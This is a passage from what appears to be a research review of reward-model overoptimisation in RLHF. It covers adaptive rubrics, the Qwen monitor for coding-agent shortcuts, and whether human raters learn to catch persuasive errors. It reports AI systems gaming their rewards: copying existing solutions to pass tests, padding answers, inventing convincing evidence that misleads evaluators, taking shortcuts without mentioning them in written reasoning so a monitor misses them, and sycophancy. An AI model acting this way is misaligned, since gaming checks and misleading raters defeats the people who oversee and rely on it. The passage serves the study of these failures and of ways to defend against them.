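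This result is compatible with the steady improvement that Wolf and colleagues found, despite the apparent tension. Their most reliable runs restarted the policy every round and kept all the old comparisons, both of which stop the latest exploit from dominating the data. Their runs that continued from an overoptimised policy did fail to recover.

### The errors that raters share

The errors discussed so far are differences between a reward model's judgments and those of its raters. Retraining can reduce them because each new batch of ratings shows how the raters judge the latest outputs. But these ratings provide no information about faults that the raters don't notice.

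Suppose raters prefer one kind of confident mistake to a correct but hedged answer 70% of the time. The usual formula converts this preference to a reward lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, for the mistake. A reward model trained on few labels might put the lead at 0.5 or 1.2, but with more labels its estimate will settle at 0.85. With that lead and a penalty strength of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of the mistake relative to the correct answer by 69. Another million comparisons from the same raters would make the estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

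If the raters can't tell the two answers apart, both earn the same score, and training with a KL penalty leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, as with the consistent detector described earlier.

Raters' independent mistakes mostly average out, like a verifier's random errors, so a reward model can be more accurate than any single rater. Bai and colleagues found weak evidence of this, although they suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unrepresentative. Their largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the raters did.

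They also describe an error that many raters shared. They had told raters that lying isn't helpful and instructed them to reward only honest answers, but they did not expect much fact-checking. Raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Such choices do not train a reward model to penalise invented links, and retraining will not change that if the same raters judge the next batch in the same way.

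It can be hard to tell whether a reward model inherited an error from its raters. In another example from Bai and colleagues, the reward model scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work much higher than an admission of ignorance. They suggest this happened because researchers had written the wrong answer, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models. If so, the problem was missing data, and training on comparisons of similar answers would correct it. But if most raters would also choose the wrong account, those comparisons would strengthen the error. Showing raters the two answers would settle whether they make the same mistake. A later section discusses whether raters can learn to catch such mistakes.

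Neither simulation can test for inherited errors, because in both, the model that labelled the comparisons also supplied the final score. The simulated rater was therefore right by definition, and a reward model that copied it perfectly would show no overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since real raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Wolf and colleagues likewise measured a narrowing gap between the reward model and its rater. A simulation could test for inheritance if one model with a known blind spot labelled the comparisons and another without it scored the results.

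Experiments with real raters can have the same weakness. Bai and colleagues showed that crowdworkers preferred the policy produced by retraining. But crowdworkers had also supplied the labels, so neither the training nor the evaluation would have caught any fault they overlooked.

Removing a shared error requires information from outside the existing judgments. In one approach, described by Nie and colleagues, Meta changed the questions it asked annotators as it learned of new failures, and always asked whether an answer refused a reasonable request or repeated a stock phrase. Annotators are more likely to notice a fault when asked about it directly, but someone has to discover the fault before Meta can add the question.

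## Does revising the reward during training reduce undetected defects?

A policy can change thousands of times before its reward model is retrained. Some newer methods revise the reward during training, using a language model to look for faults that people would otherwise have to find. The best evidence suggests that this can reduce known kinds of defect, but the result depends on what evidence the revisions use and whether anyone tests them first. In one comparison, two methods that kept revising their criteria produced more defects than two with fixed criteria.

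Most of these methods score outputs with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each output. A revision can add a criterion, change how the model scores an existing one, or change how the scores combine into a single reward.

### How EvoRS revises its reward

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, writing to instructions and playing characters in conversation. A model with 27 billion parameters scored the outputs. A third model, GPT-5.4, acted as the designer of the reward system and never scored outputs for training. Every five training steps, the reward system went through a possible revision:

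1. The designer read recent outputs, together with the score that each part of the reward system had given them, and looked for a recurring fault.
2. It proposed several small changes that might correct the fault.
3. The software ran the current reward system and each proposed version on the same recent outputs. These came from prompts whose answers had scored high, low or very unevenly, plus some random prompts.
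4. The software threw out any version that caused errors, made the scores noticeably less reliable, or gave nearly equal scores to different answers.
5. The version that best corrected the fault without disturbing the scores of good outputs replaced the current one. If no version was an improvement, the reward stayed as it was.

Because every version scores the same outputs, any difference in the scores must come from the change to the reward.

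In the writing run, the designer noticed high scores for answers that contained leftover template text, padding and suspiciously precise figures. At step 15, the system adopted a penalty that multiplied the whole reward by a number no greater than 1. At step 60, the designer proposed a stricter penalty for stray characters from other scripts. In the replay, this penalty worked unreliably and lowered the scores of ordinary technical writing, so the system rejected it.

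The way scores combine can matter as much as the criteria. Suppose an answer full of fabricated statistics scores 0.9 on each of six criteria, and an honest answer scores 0.7 on each. On a new criterion for accuracy, the first answer scores 0.2 and the honest answer scores 1. If the reward is the average of all seven scores, the first answer still wins, by 0.80 to 0.74. If the reward is the average of the first six multiplied by the seventh, the honest answer wins by 0.70 to 0.18.

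### The comparison with other rubrics

Li and colleagues compared EvoRS with two fixed and two adaptive methods, using the same policy, prompts and number of training steps. One fixed method used a single rubric for the whole task, and the other used a separate rubric for each prompt. One adaptive method added criteria after examining recent outputs, and the other wrote new criteria for each pair of outputs it compared.

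They then measured a hacking rate, the share of outputs that contained a shortcut from a prepared list. For writing, the list had three shortcuts: unsupported detail that gives a false impression of expertise, statements in the answer that it meets the requirements, and polish on one visible quality at the expense of the task. For roleplay, the only shortcut listed was padding with generic drama, and the rate was measured per conversation turn. Three other language models scored quality on a scale up to 100.

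| | Writing: hacking rate | Writing: quality | Roleplay: hacking rate | Roleplay: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 54.9 | 6.06% | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for the whole task | 13.8% | 56.3 | 7.43% | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 14.7% | 56.5 | 8.52% | 60.0 |
| Criteria added from recent outputs | 11.0% | 56.2 | 9.58% | 59.6 |
| New criteria for each pair | 10.1% | 56.4 | 8.83% | 58.6 |
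| EvoRS | 6.5% | 57.0 | 5.25% | 65.7 |

On writing tasks, training against a fixed rubric nearly doubled the hacking rate. The two adaptive rubrics limited the increase, and only EvoRS ended below the starting rate. Its 1.2-point drop is about what chance alone would typically produce if the audit covered all 1,000 of the benchmark's writing tasks. The 3.6-point gap between EvoRS and the next best method is three times as large and probably real.

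In roleplay, both adaptive rubrics had higher hacking rates than both fixed ones. All four methods also left the policy worse at the task than it was before training. Updating criteria from recent outputs therefore does not guarantee fewer defects.

Counts of repeated sentences, which don't depend on any model's judgment, support the roleplay result. Before training, 7.0% of the sentences in the policy's roleplay were repeats. Training with the fixed rubrics raised this to 10.9% and 15.8%, and training with the adaptive ones raised it to 23.1% and 13.6%. Training with EvoRS lowered it to 1.1%.

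The hacking rate counts listed shortcuts whether or not the reward system scored them highly, so it is an upper limit on the undetected rate for those shortcuts. It omits every other kind of defect, but a second audit looked for outright failures, such as unfilled placeholders in a finished letter or a character who steps out of the role. With EvoRS, these failures fell from 27.8% to 19.9% of outputs in writing and from 13.0% to 10.0% in roleplay.

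Some of EvoRS's advantage over the other adaptive methods may come from its designer, the model that revises the reward. EvoRS used GPT-5.4, whereas the other two used the 27-billion-parameter model. When Li and colleagues let the designer change only the criteria, as the other methods do, the hacking rates were 6.0% in writing and 6.54% in roleplay, still far below those of the other adaptive methods. Letting the designer also change how the reward scores and combines the criteria mattered more for quality in roleplay, which was 61.2 without this freedom and 65.7 with it.

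Comparing several proposals seems to matter too. Without that step, the hacking rate was 10.8% in writing, about the same as for the other adaptive methods, and 6.85% in roleplay. Without the option to reject every proposal, the rate was lower in writing, at 5.4%, but higher in roleplay, at 7.99%.

### Using the finished reward from the start

Li and colleagues also trained a new policy from the first step against EvoRS's final reward system, without revising it. The new policy's quality was lower than the original's on both tasks, at 56.3 instead of 57.0 in writing and 60.6 instead of 65.7 in roleplay. The roleplay score was slightly worse than before any training. This suggests that the original policy's higher quality did not come from the final reward system alone, because the new policy had that system throughout.

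The effect on hacking rates is less clear. In roleplay, the rate was 7.17% with the finished reward and 5.25% with the reward that kept changing. In writing, the finished reward did slightly better, at 5.4% against 6.5%, and its rate was less than half that of either ordinary fixed rubric. Most of the reduction in writing shortcuts therefore seems to come from what the reward penalised rather than from revising it during training.

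For writing, the finished system worked much like a committed detector. But its rules came from observing how an earlier policy responded, so finding them still required an adaptive run.

There are at least two possible reasons why this failed in roleplay. The second policy may have found shortcuts that the first had not, or the finished reward may have suited a trained policy's outputs better than those of a policy early in training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive reward fixed in advance cannot replace one that evolves. Their results support this conclusion for roleplay and, more weakly, for writing quality, but not for shortcuts in writing.

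### A monitor with a growing list of shortcuts

Alibaba's Qwen team applied a similar idea to coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The agents had to fix problems in real software projects and earned a reward if their changes passed the project's tests. Such tests check only the finished code, so a copied solution earns the same reward as one the agent worked out itself.

The team had already closed several known loopholes. A review of the agents' behaviour found that most of the remaining shortcuts were associated with lower success rates. But attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Although only 4% of attempts used this shortcut, a reward based on the tests alone would tend to reinforce it.

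The team therefore added a monitor that lowers the reward when an agent's record of actions matches a list of suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, a language model looks for new shortcuts in recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Patterns that recur go on the list before the next stretch. The tests stay the same, so the monitor is the part of the detector that adapts.

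The team evaluated agents trained with and without the monitor on three sets of programming problems. These are the averages:

| Share of all attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a listed shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with a listed shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

If every listed shortcut counts as a defect, the second row shows the tests' undetected rate, which fell by 98%. The total pass rate also fell, by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the agents worse. During training without the monitor, the same developer could have wrongly concluded that the agents were improving, because the pass rate could rise while a growing share of the successes depended on shortcuts.

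This comparison shows the effect of having a monitor, but to measure the effect of updating it, the team would have needed another run with a monitor whose list never changed. Such a monitor might have done nearly as well, just as the finished reward in *EvoRS* suppressed writing shortcuts without further revision.

### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

The Qwen team concludes much more broadly that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". It argues that any test or judge only approximates what people want, and a more capable policy finds more cases where the two differ. Several results from earlier sections are consistent with this. The gold reward fell when Gao and colleagues trained policies for too long against a fixed reward model, and Marklund and colleagues proved that an imperfect fixed reward can lead to catastrophe if the agent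 is capable enough.

The claim is too strong if it covers all fixed rewards. A program that correctly checks formal proofs never needs to change, because even a more capable prover cannot get an invalid proof past it. The prover might prove the wrong statement, but only if someone wrote down the wrong one.

*The Verification Horizon* itself includes a case where a better fixed detector solved the problem. The team trained models to build web pages and compared several judges. When a judge looked only at screenshots or source code, longer code could raise the score, and the policy learned to write more and more of it. Another judge operated each page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms. The policy trained against it scored higher on test problems, and its outputs did not grow longer. The improvement came from better evidence about each page, without any updates to the judge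 in response to the policy.

The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so no automatic check of software can be perfect. But the theorem doesn't imply that a fixed check gets worse as the policy improves, and it applies equally to a check that someone updates every day.

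A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. If a fixed reward overrates some kind of defect, training may be safe while the policy cannot produce that defect. Once the policy is capable enough to produce the defect, training will favour it. Zhang's models may have been too small to show this.

### Where the evidence for a revision comes from

Revising the reward helps only if something reveals the defect, and revising it often does not ensure that. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a reward that gains a new criterion at fixed intervals of training steps. Although this reward changes, it is a fixed detector in the sense used here, because the judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training and the schedule does not depend on how the policy behaves.

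In *AudioRSI* (2026), the judge is a copy of the policy. It compares different lines of reasoning about the same audio recording, and its verdicts form part of the reward. The judge can improve along with the policy, but it has no information that the policy lacks, so it will probably also miss errors that the policy cannot detect. The method also rewards correct final answers, which does not depend on the judge's verdicts.

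*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a policy that writes its own criteria could pick a few trivial ones that any answer would satisfy. The paper therefore also scores answers against a rubric from another source.

Other methods bring in new evidence. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds its rubric by comparing the policy's current answers with those of a teacher model. The comparison can reveal any fault that the teacher avoids, but not one that both models share.

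*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to research questions online and write reports with citations. Before training, a language model used web search results to write a few permanent criteria for each question. At every training step, this language model read several answers from the model being trained, along with the material that model had found, and added new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that the existing criteria did not cover, and others penalised faults such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

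The added criteria improved the average score on outside benchmarks by up to two points over the permanent criteria alone, and the gap widened during training. The gain did not depend on a stronger judge. When Shao and colleagues used the policy's own starting model, with 8 billion parameters, to write and apply the criteria, training still improved the average by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points when they used GPT-4.1 models. The model writing the criteria had an advantage because it could compare several answers and use the search results. In a separate test with fixed criteria, those based on a web search also did better than those written without one, by 1.1 points.

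The method has a weakness similar to that of inspections that stop once they find nothing. To keep the list short, it drops any added criterion that gives every sampled answer the same score. If the policy stops copying its sources, all answers score the same on the criterion against copying, so the method drops it and the policy can start copying again. The language model writes new criteria at every step, so it may restore this one if copying returns, but the policy may earn rewards for copying in the meantime.

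In Li and colleagues' comparison, the method that added criteria from recent outputs was their adaptation of this one. It had the highest hacking rate in roleplay, which may be partly because their version had no searches to draw on. A web search can show that a report contains a false claim, but it is little help in judging whether a character's speech is padded.

### When correcting one defect creates another

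Even an accurate diagnosis can lead to a harmful revision. Suppose a reward model gives a long, careful answer 1 point and a short, overconfident mistake 0.9 points. The developer notices that the reward model favours length and subtracts 0.2 from long answers. The careful answer now scores 0.8, less than the mistake. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and the penalty strength is β = 0.2, the KL formula gives the careful answer a 62% share of the two before the correction and a 38% share after it. Because the answers get shorter on average, the revision would look successful if the developer checked only length.

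In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this in a real training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a published reward model, with and without a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens (words or parts of words) long instead of 204. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage.

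They also prove that a fixed set of test outputs cannot, in general, distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. Each test output has the same original reward, corrected reward and true quality across all four. The correction succeeds fully in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, and makes the trained policy worse in the other two. The results differ because the trained policy depends on how often the starting policy produced each kind of output, which the test set may not reflect.

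A second proof shows what evidence would be enough to establish that a correction to the reward succeeded. The developer trains one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compares their outputs. The correction has succeeded if true quality has risen and no other unwanted feature, such as overconfidence or flattery, has changed. This comparison requires a measure of true quality and a list of features to watch. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in rewards and found none that reported all of this evidence.

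The replay step in EvoRS has a similar limitation. It shows how a proposed reward scores outputs the policy has already produced, but not what the policy will produce after training against that reward. Frequent revisions reduce the risk from side effects because the designer sees new outputs five steps later and can respond, but only if they recognise the side effect as a fault.

### Measuring with the detector itself

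In the Qwen study, the monitor that lowered the agents' reward also determined which solutions counted as free of shortcuts. A solution that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list therefore received the full reward and appeared in the table as clean. The 0.56% undetected rate covers only listed shortcuts.

The true undetected rate after training with the monitor could be much higher than 0.56%. If none of the agents trained without the monitor used an unlisted shortcut, and the whole 20.31-point rise in clean solutions came from such shortcuts, the true rate would have fallen from 28.57% to only about 20.9%, with every number in the table unchanged.

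Training against a monitor can favour the shortcuts it misses, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The Qwen monitor is harder to evade because it examines actions, and an agent must obtain a solution before copying it. Unlisted shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the published figures do not rule out that they explain part of it.

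Regularly reviewing recent attempts helps because it can find shortcuts that nobody expected. However, like the imperfect auditors discussed earlier, the reviewer can add only what it recognises.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, performance measured by independent criteria can stall or decline. Scores from inside the training loop may not reveal this, so the evaluation needs a measure that neither the policy nor the evaluator has trained on.

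Li and colleagues used a separate audit. They fixed the list of shortcuts before comparing the methods, kept it from the designer, and withheld from the auditing model which method had produced each output. Three models repeated part of the roleplay audit, and all ranked EvoRS best, the untrained policy second and the rubrics fixed for each prompt last. On 60 random outputs, the majority verdict of human reviewers matched one auditing model's verdict 90% of the time and another's 88% of the time. These checks make it unlikely that the policy trained with EvoRS only learned to satisfy its own reward.

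The audit could still miss new kinds of defect, because Li and colleagues based their list on the outputs of the untrained model. The list covers shortcuts that already existed and that training might amplify, but not those the policy first discovered during training. The quality scores and the counts of repeated sentences cover some of this gap because they do not depend on the list.

Shao and colleagues also used outside benchmarks, whose criteria people had written or checked, and found that a higher reward during training did not always mean a better score on them. But the benchmarks measure the overall quality of answers, so we cannot tell from the two-point gain whether undetected defects became rarer.

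An independent measure can also show when a revision has made a detector worse. In another part of *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team revised its instructions to a language model that judged whole software projects, and compared the model's verdicts with the results of the projects' original tests. Given up to four attempts at the same project, the judge picked the best one 57.9% of the time under the first revision and 67.4% under the fourth. The fifth revision added more detailed rules, and accuracy fell to 59.6%. Without the original tests, the team might have mistaken the fifth revision for an improvement.

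Human reviewers could check the coding monitor in a similar way, by examining a random sample of the solutions it labelled clean and estimating how many depended on an unlisted shortcut. If they did the same for a second run whose monitor kept its original list, the difference would show how much the updates contributed.

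## Do human raters learn to see the errors they miss?

A reward model tends to miss the errors its raters miss, so retraining corrects this only if the raters learn to notice those errors or someone else does. People can get better at judging AI output within a single session if they find out after each judgment whether they were right. Raters seldom get this feedback when labelling preferences. Their judgments can also change for reasons other than learning, such as fatigue.

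### What raters accept after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers before and after a model is trained for human approval. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

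Each model had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained one copy of the reading model using a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another using one built from general chat preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

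| | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Judgments that were mistaken, before | Judgments that were mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models were barely more accurate after training, but evaluators accepted 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more of their outputs.

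These figures also allow an estimate of the undetected rate. The acceptance rate counts all outputs that pass, whether correct or defective, and the share of mistaken judgments counts defective outputs that pass and correct ones that fail. Their sum is the share of correct outputs plus twice the undetected rate. If the share of correct outputs did not change, the undetected rate rose by half the combined increase in these two measures, or about 11, 8 and 14 points.

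The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong outputs had become harder to recognise. On reading questions, the untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, whereas the trained model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's were harder to read and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

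### A dispute about the training

It is less clear that ordinary training would produce such a model. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading models had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training software cut the passages so short that, by a language model's assessment, 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

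Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on details of the setup, and most of the gain in accuracy came from access to the passage.

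Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the information was missing by design, because real judges often lack the time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper did not disclose this. Disclosure matters here because the paper presented its training as standard practice. If a model can find the right answer, it may increase its reward by being correct, but otherwise it can do so only by arguing better.

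Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so their critique does not overturn those results. They did not retrain the programming model either, but they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. The original experiment is still good evidence that people can miss many more defects when a model becomes more persuasive, but it is weak evidence about how often normal training has this effect. Its models are also now old and small.

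The study by Wen and colleagues also can't show whether raters learn, because it compared two versions of a model, not the same evaluator's early and late judgments, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. Some of the errors probably came from the three-minute limit, which practice would not have removed. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read.

### Learning from immediate feedback

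*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested learning directly, though on a different task. Its 255 participants, all native Czech speakers, saw pairs of short texts. In each pair, a person and GPT-4o had each continued the same source. Each participant judged 17 pairs, not counting attention checks. About half saw the right answer after every pair, and the rest got no results until the end.

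Participants were right 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.5% without it, while guessing would give 50%. Only the feedback group improved during the session. According to the fitted model, each additional pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%, so someone who began at 55% would reach about 74% after 16 pairs. The results for individual pairs were noisy, but the feedback group did consistently better in the second half.

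Feedback also made people's confidence more informative. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain, and did worse than chance at the highest level of confidence. With feedback, high confidence usually meant a correct answer. A developer who gives more weight to confident raters could make the labels worse if those raters have never had feedback.

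Participants made mistakes partly because they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, though they found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. Feedback weakened this habit but didn't remove it. Several people in the other group were wrong far more often than chance would explain, probably because they kept applying a bad rule. They resemble the detector described earlier that learns from its own verdicts and repeats its mistakes.

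### Experience without formal training

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found much greater skill among five annotators who often used language models for writing. The annotators judged whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, although they had received no special training or feedback. They did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased AI text or altered it to seem more human.

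A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Five independent judges who were each right 93% of the time would also get about one article in 300 wrong. The result is still impressive, but it does not mean each annotator was almost perfect.

Milička and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who used AI more often did no better at their task. This may be because the Czech texts had only about 100 words, while Russell and colleagues used whole articles. It may also be because Russell and colleagues selected people who used AI for writing, whereas Milička and colleagues asked how often participants used language models for any purpose. Neither study followed people as they became frequent users, so we don't know whether experience made Russell's annotators skilled or whether people who are already good at judging prose are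 more likely to use AI for writing.

Subject-matter experience alone seems to help less. Milička and colleagues describe a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues in which both new and experienced teachers were overconfident about spotting AI-written student essays. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but could not classify weak ones correctly, perhaps because they did not expect AI to write badly.

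### Why hidden errors are harder to learn

People who ask ChatGPT for a draft know that an AI wrote it, so ordinary use incidentally gives them labelled examples of AI writing, but the AI's mistakes are not labelled. Someone who gets a convincing wrong answer to a factual question learns nothing about such errors unless they check the answer or something later goes wrong.

Authorship also affects a whole text, so a reader has many chances to notice it. Russell and colleagues report that their annotators relied heavily on particular words but also considered formality, originality and clarity. An error, by contrast, may be in a single number or line of code, with everything around it correct. Different errors may also have little in common, as Zhang found with wrong programs, so learning to recognise one may not help a rater find others.

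Cues that help identify a text's author can mislead someone looking for errors in it. A formal style, for example, may suggest that a model wrote an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

Experts have difficulty finding errors even when their task is to check for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They missed 56% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They did have some sense of which assessments were wrong. Given one planted error and one correct assessment, they agreed less with the error 77% of the time. But they rarely acted on that sense, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong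 and 17% where it was right.

These experts could probably improve, as Milička's participants did, if someone showed them which errors they had missed. But the trainer would first have to find or plant each error.

### What raters find out during labelling

In these learning experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers. Milička and colleagues, for example, knew which text GPT-4o had written because they had generated it. But a developer who collects preferences often has no independent answer to compare them with, which is why it needs raters. A user who later runs a faulty program may discover the fault, but the rater who approved it normally won't hear about it.

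A supervisor can check some labels closely and correct the rater, but the rater may get very few corrections this way. Suppose a rater makes 500 comparisons a week and misses an error in 5% of them. If a supervisor rechecks a random 2% of the comparisons and always finds the error, the rater gets about one correction every two weeks. Participants in the Czech feedback group got about six corrections each in one sitting, which would take this rater about three months.

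Planting known errors would give raters many more chances to learn. If 5% of the comparisons contained a planted error, the rater would encounter 25 a week and could get immediate feedback on each. But this can only teach raters to notice kinds of error that the developer already knows about.

Agreement with other raters is easier to measure than correctness, but it is a poor substitute. If most raters prefer a confident mistake to a cautious correct answer, a supervisor who rewards agreement will teach the few who noticed the mistake to stop objecting to it.

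Even accurate feedback may help little if it arrives late. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant rejected a confused answer about the planet Venus and then praised it as "specific and accurate".

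This does not mean 91% of preference labels are wrong, because Wu created the swaps and the page did not show the two answers side by side. But if people cannot recall moments later which of two unfamiliar answers they chose, telling them the following week that they chose badly will probably teach them little. A useful correction would need to show both answers again and point out the error.

The policy may also change before raters have learned its tendencies. Meta and Anthropic updated their policies roughly weekly, so a lesson about last month's policy may be out of date. Learning to check citations remains useful because any policy can produce invented sources, but a rater who learns that a certain phrase signals one policy's uncertainty has to start again when retraining removes that phrase.

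The miss rate may not fall even if raters improve, as Anthropic's researchers thought theirs had. If raters become 10% better at finding errors while the policy's errors become 20% harder to find, raters will miss a larger share of them. A developer could separate changes in the raters from changes in the policy by having the same raters judge a fixed set of old outputs at regular intervals.

### Guidelines, practice tasks and turnover

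Developers can tell raters what to look for instead of waiting for them to discover it. Milička and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and colleagues that compared three kinds of brief training for recognising AI text. One group read instructions about useful and misleading cues, another saw examples with explanations, and a third compared correctly labelled pairs. All three groups improved, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the group that saw examples with explanations. Written guidelines may therefore work best if they include specific cases.

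Practice tasks with known answers can check whether raters understand the guidelines, but passing them does not guarantee good judgment later. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators warm-up examples and checked their skill, but the evaluators still accepted 30% to 47% of wrong outputs from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. An effective practice task would need to include the kind of persuasive error the evaluators later met.

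*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lists training, qualification filters, feedback, pay and task design among the factors that affect label quality. It also notes that the datasets available to outside researchers do not reliably identify the rater, and usually leave out what each rater saw earlier and how long they had worked. Without those records, outside researchers cannot tell whether a rater improved, or whether a change in the labels came from new raters replacing old ones.

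Turnover could greatly affect how many of a team's raters can recognise a certain error. Suppose a rater takes four weeks to learn to recognise it. If new raters join at a steady rate and each stays for ten weeks, 60% of the team will be able to recognise the error at any time. If each stays for only five weeks, 20% will. With steady turnover, the team's average skill may therefore remain constant even though every rater is learning.

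A developer can preserve some of this knowledge by writing it down. When Meta added questions about newly discovered faults to its annotation form, raters who joined later could benefit from what earlier raters had noticed. But a form can only cover faults that someone has described, and experienced raters may respond to cues they can't put into words.

### Fatigue and other changes

Raters' judgments also change for reasons unrelated to learning. A rater who becomes less careful in the afternoon is not an adaptive detector as defined here, because the change does not depend on what the policy has produced.

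In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for changes in accuracy among 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. The workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, but 18 of them became less accurate by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Nine of those 18 still passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so difficult images did not cause the declines.

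The pattern varied among workers. One worker's accuracy was almost perfect for about 120 images and then fell sharply. Another's briefly fell to around 15% before recovering completely. Large declines affected fewer than 1% of workers, but sorting images is much easier than checking a long argument, and the sessions were short.

Professionals' judgments can drift too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so false alarms rose. Those figures don't measure whether the radiologists also missed more cancers. A rater who became stricter in this way would reject more correct answers, which would raise the escaped share.

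Developers may not notice when drift damages the labels. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of its preferences. Reversing 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing pairs of similar quality did much more damage than reversing pairs in which one answer was clearly better. A tired rater is probably most likely to misjudge the close pairs.

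Raters' lapses mostly average out across a large team only when they are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, for instance towards emotionally reassuring answers, and they present a plan for testing this. Even if raters chose reassuring answers over otherwise equal ones only 60% of the time, instead of 50%, the best policy at a penalty strength of 0.2 would multiply the odds of reassuring answers by 7.6.

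Developers could respond by limiting session length or by giving raters the same comparisons at different times of day. Mou and colleagues propose a system that estimates a person's current reliability from their recent results and uses the estimate to choose whether to ask that person or rely on a model. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed systems that ignored drift. But the system needs data on whether some of the person's recent answers were correct, which preference labelling usually lacks.

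### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can correct an error that individual raters keep making, because it can collect evidence from other people and change its tests. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

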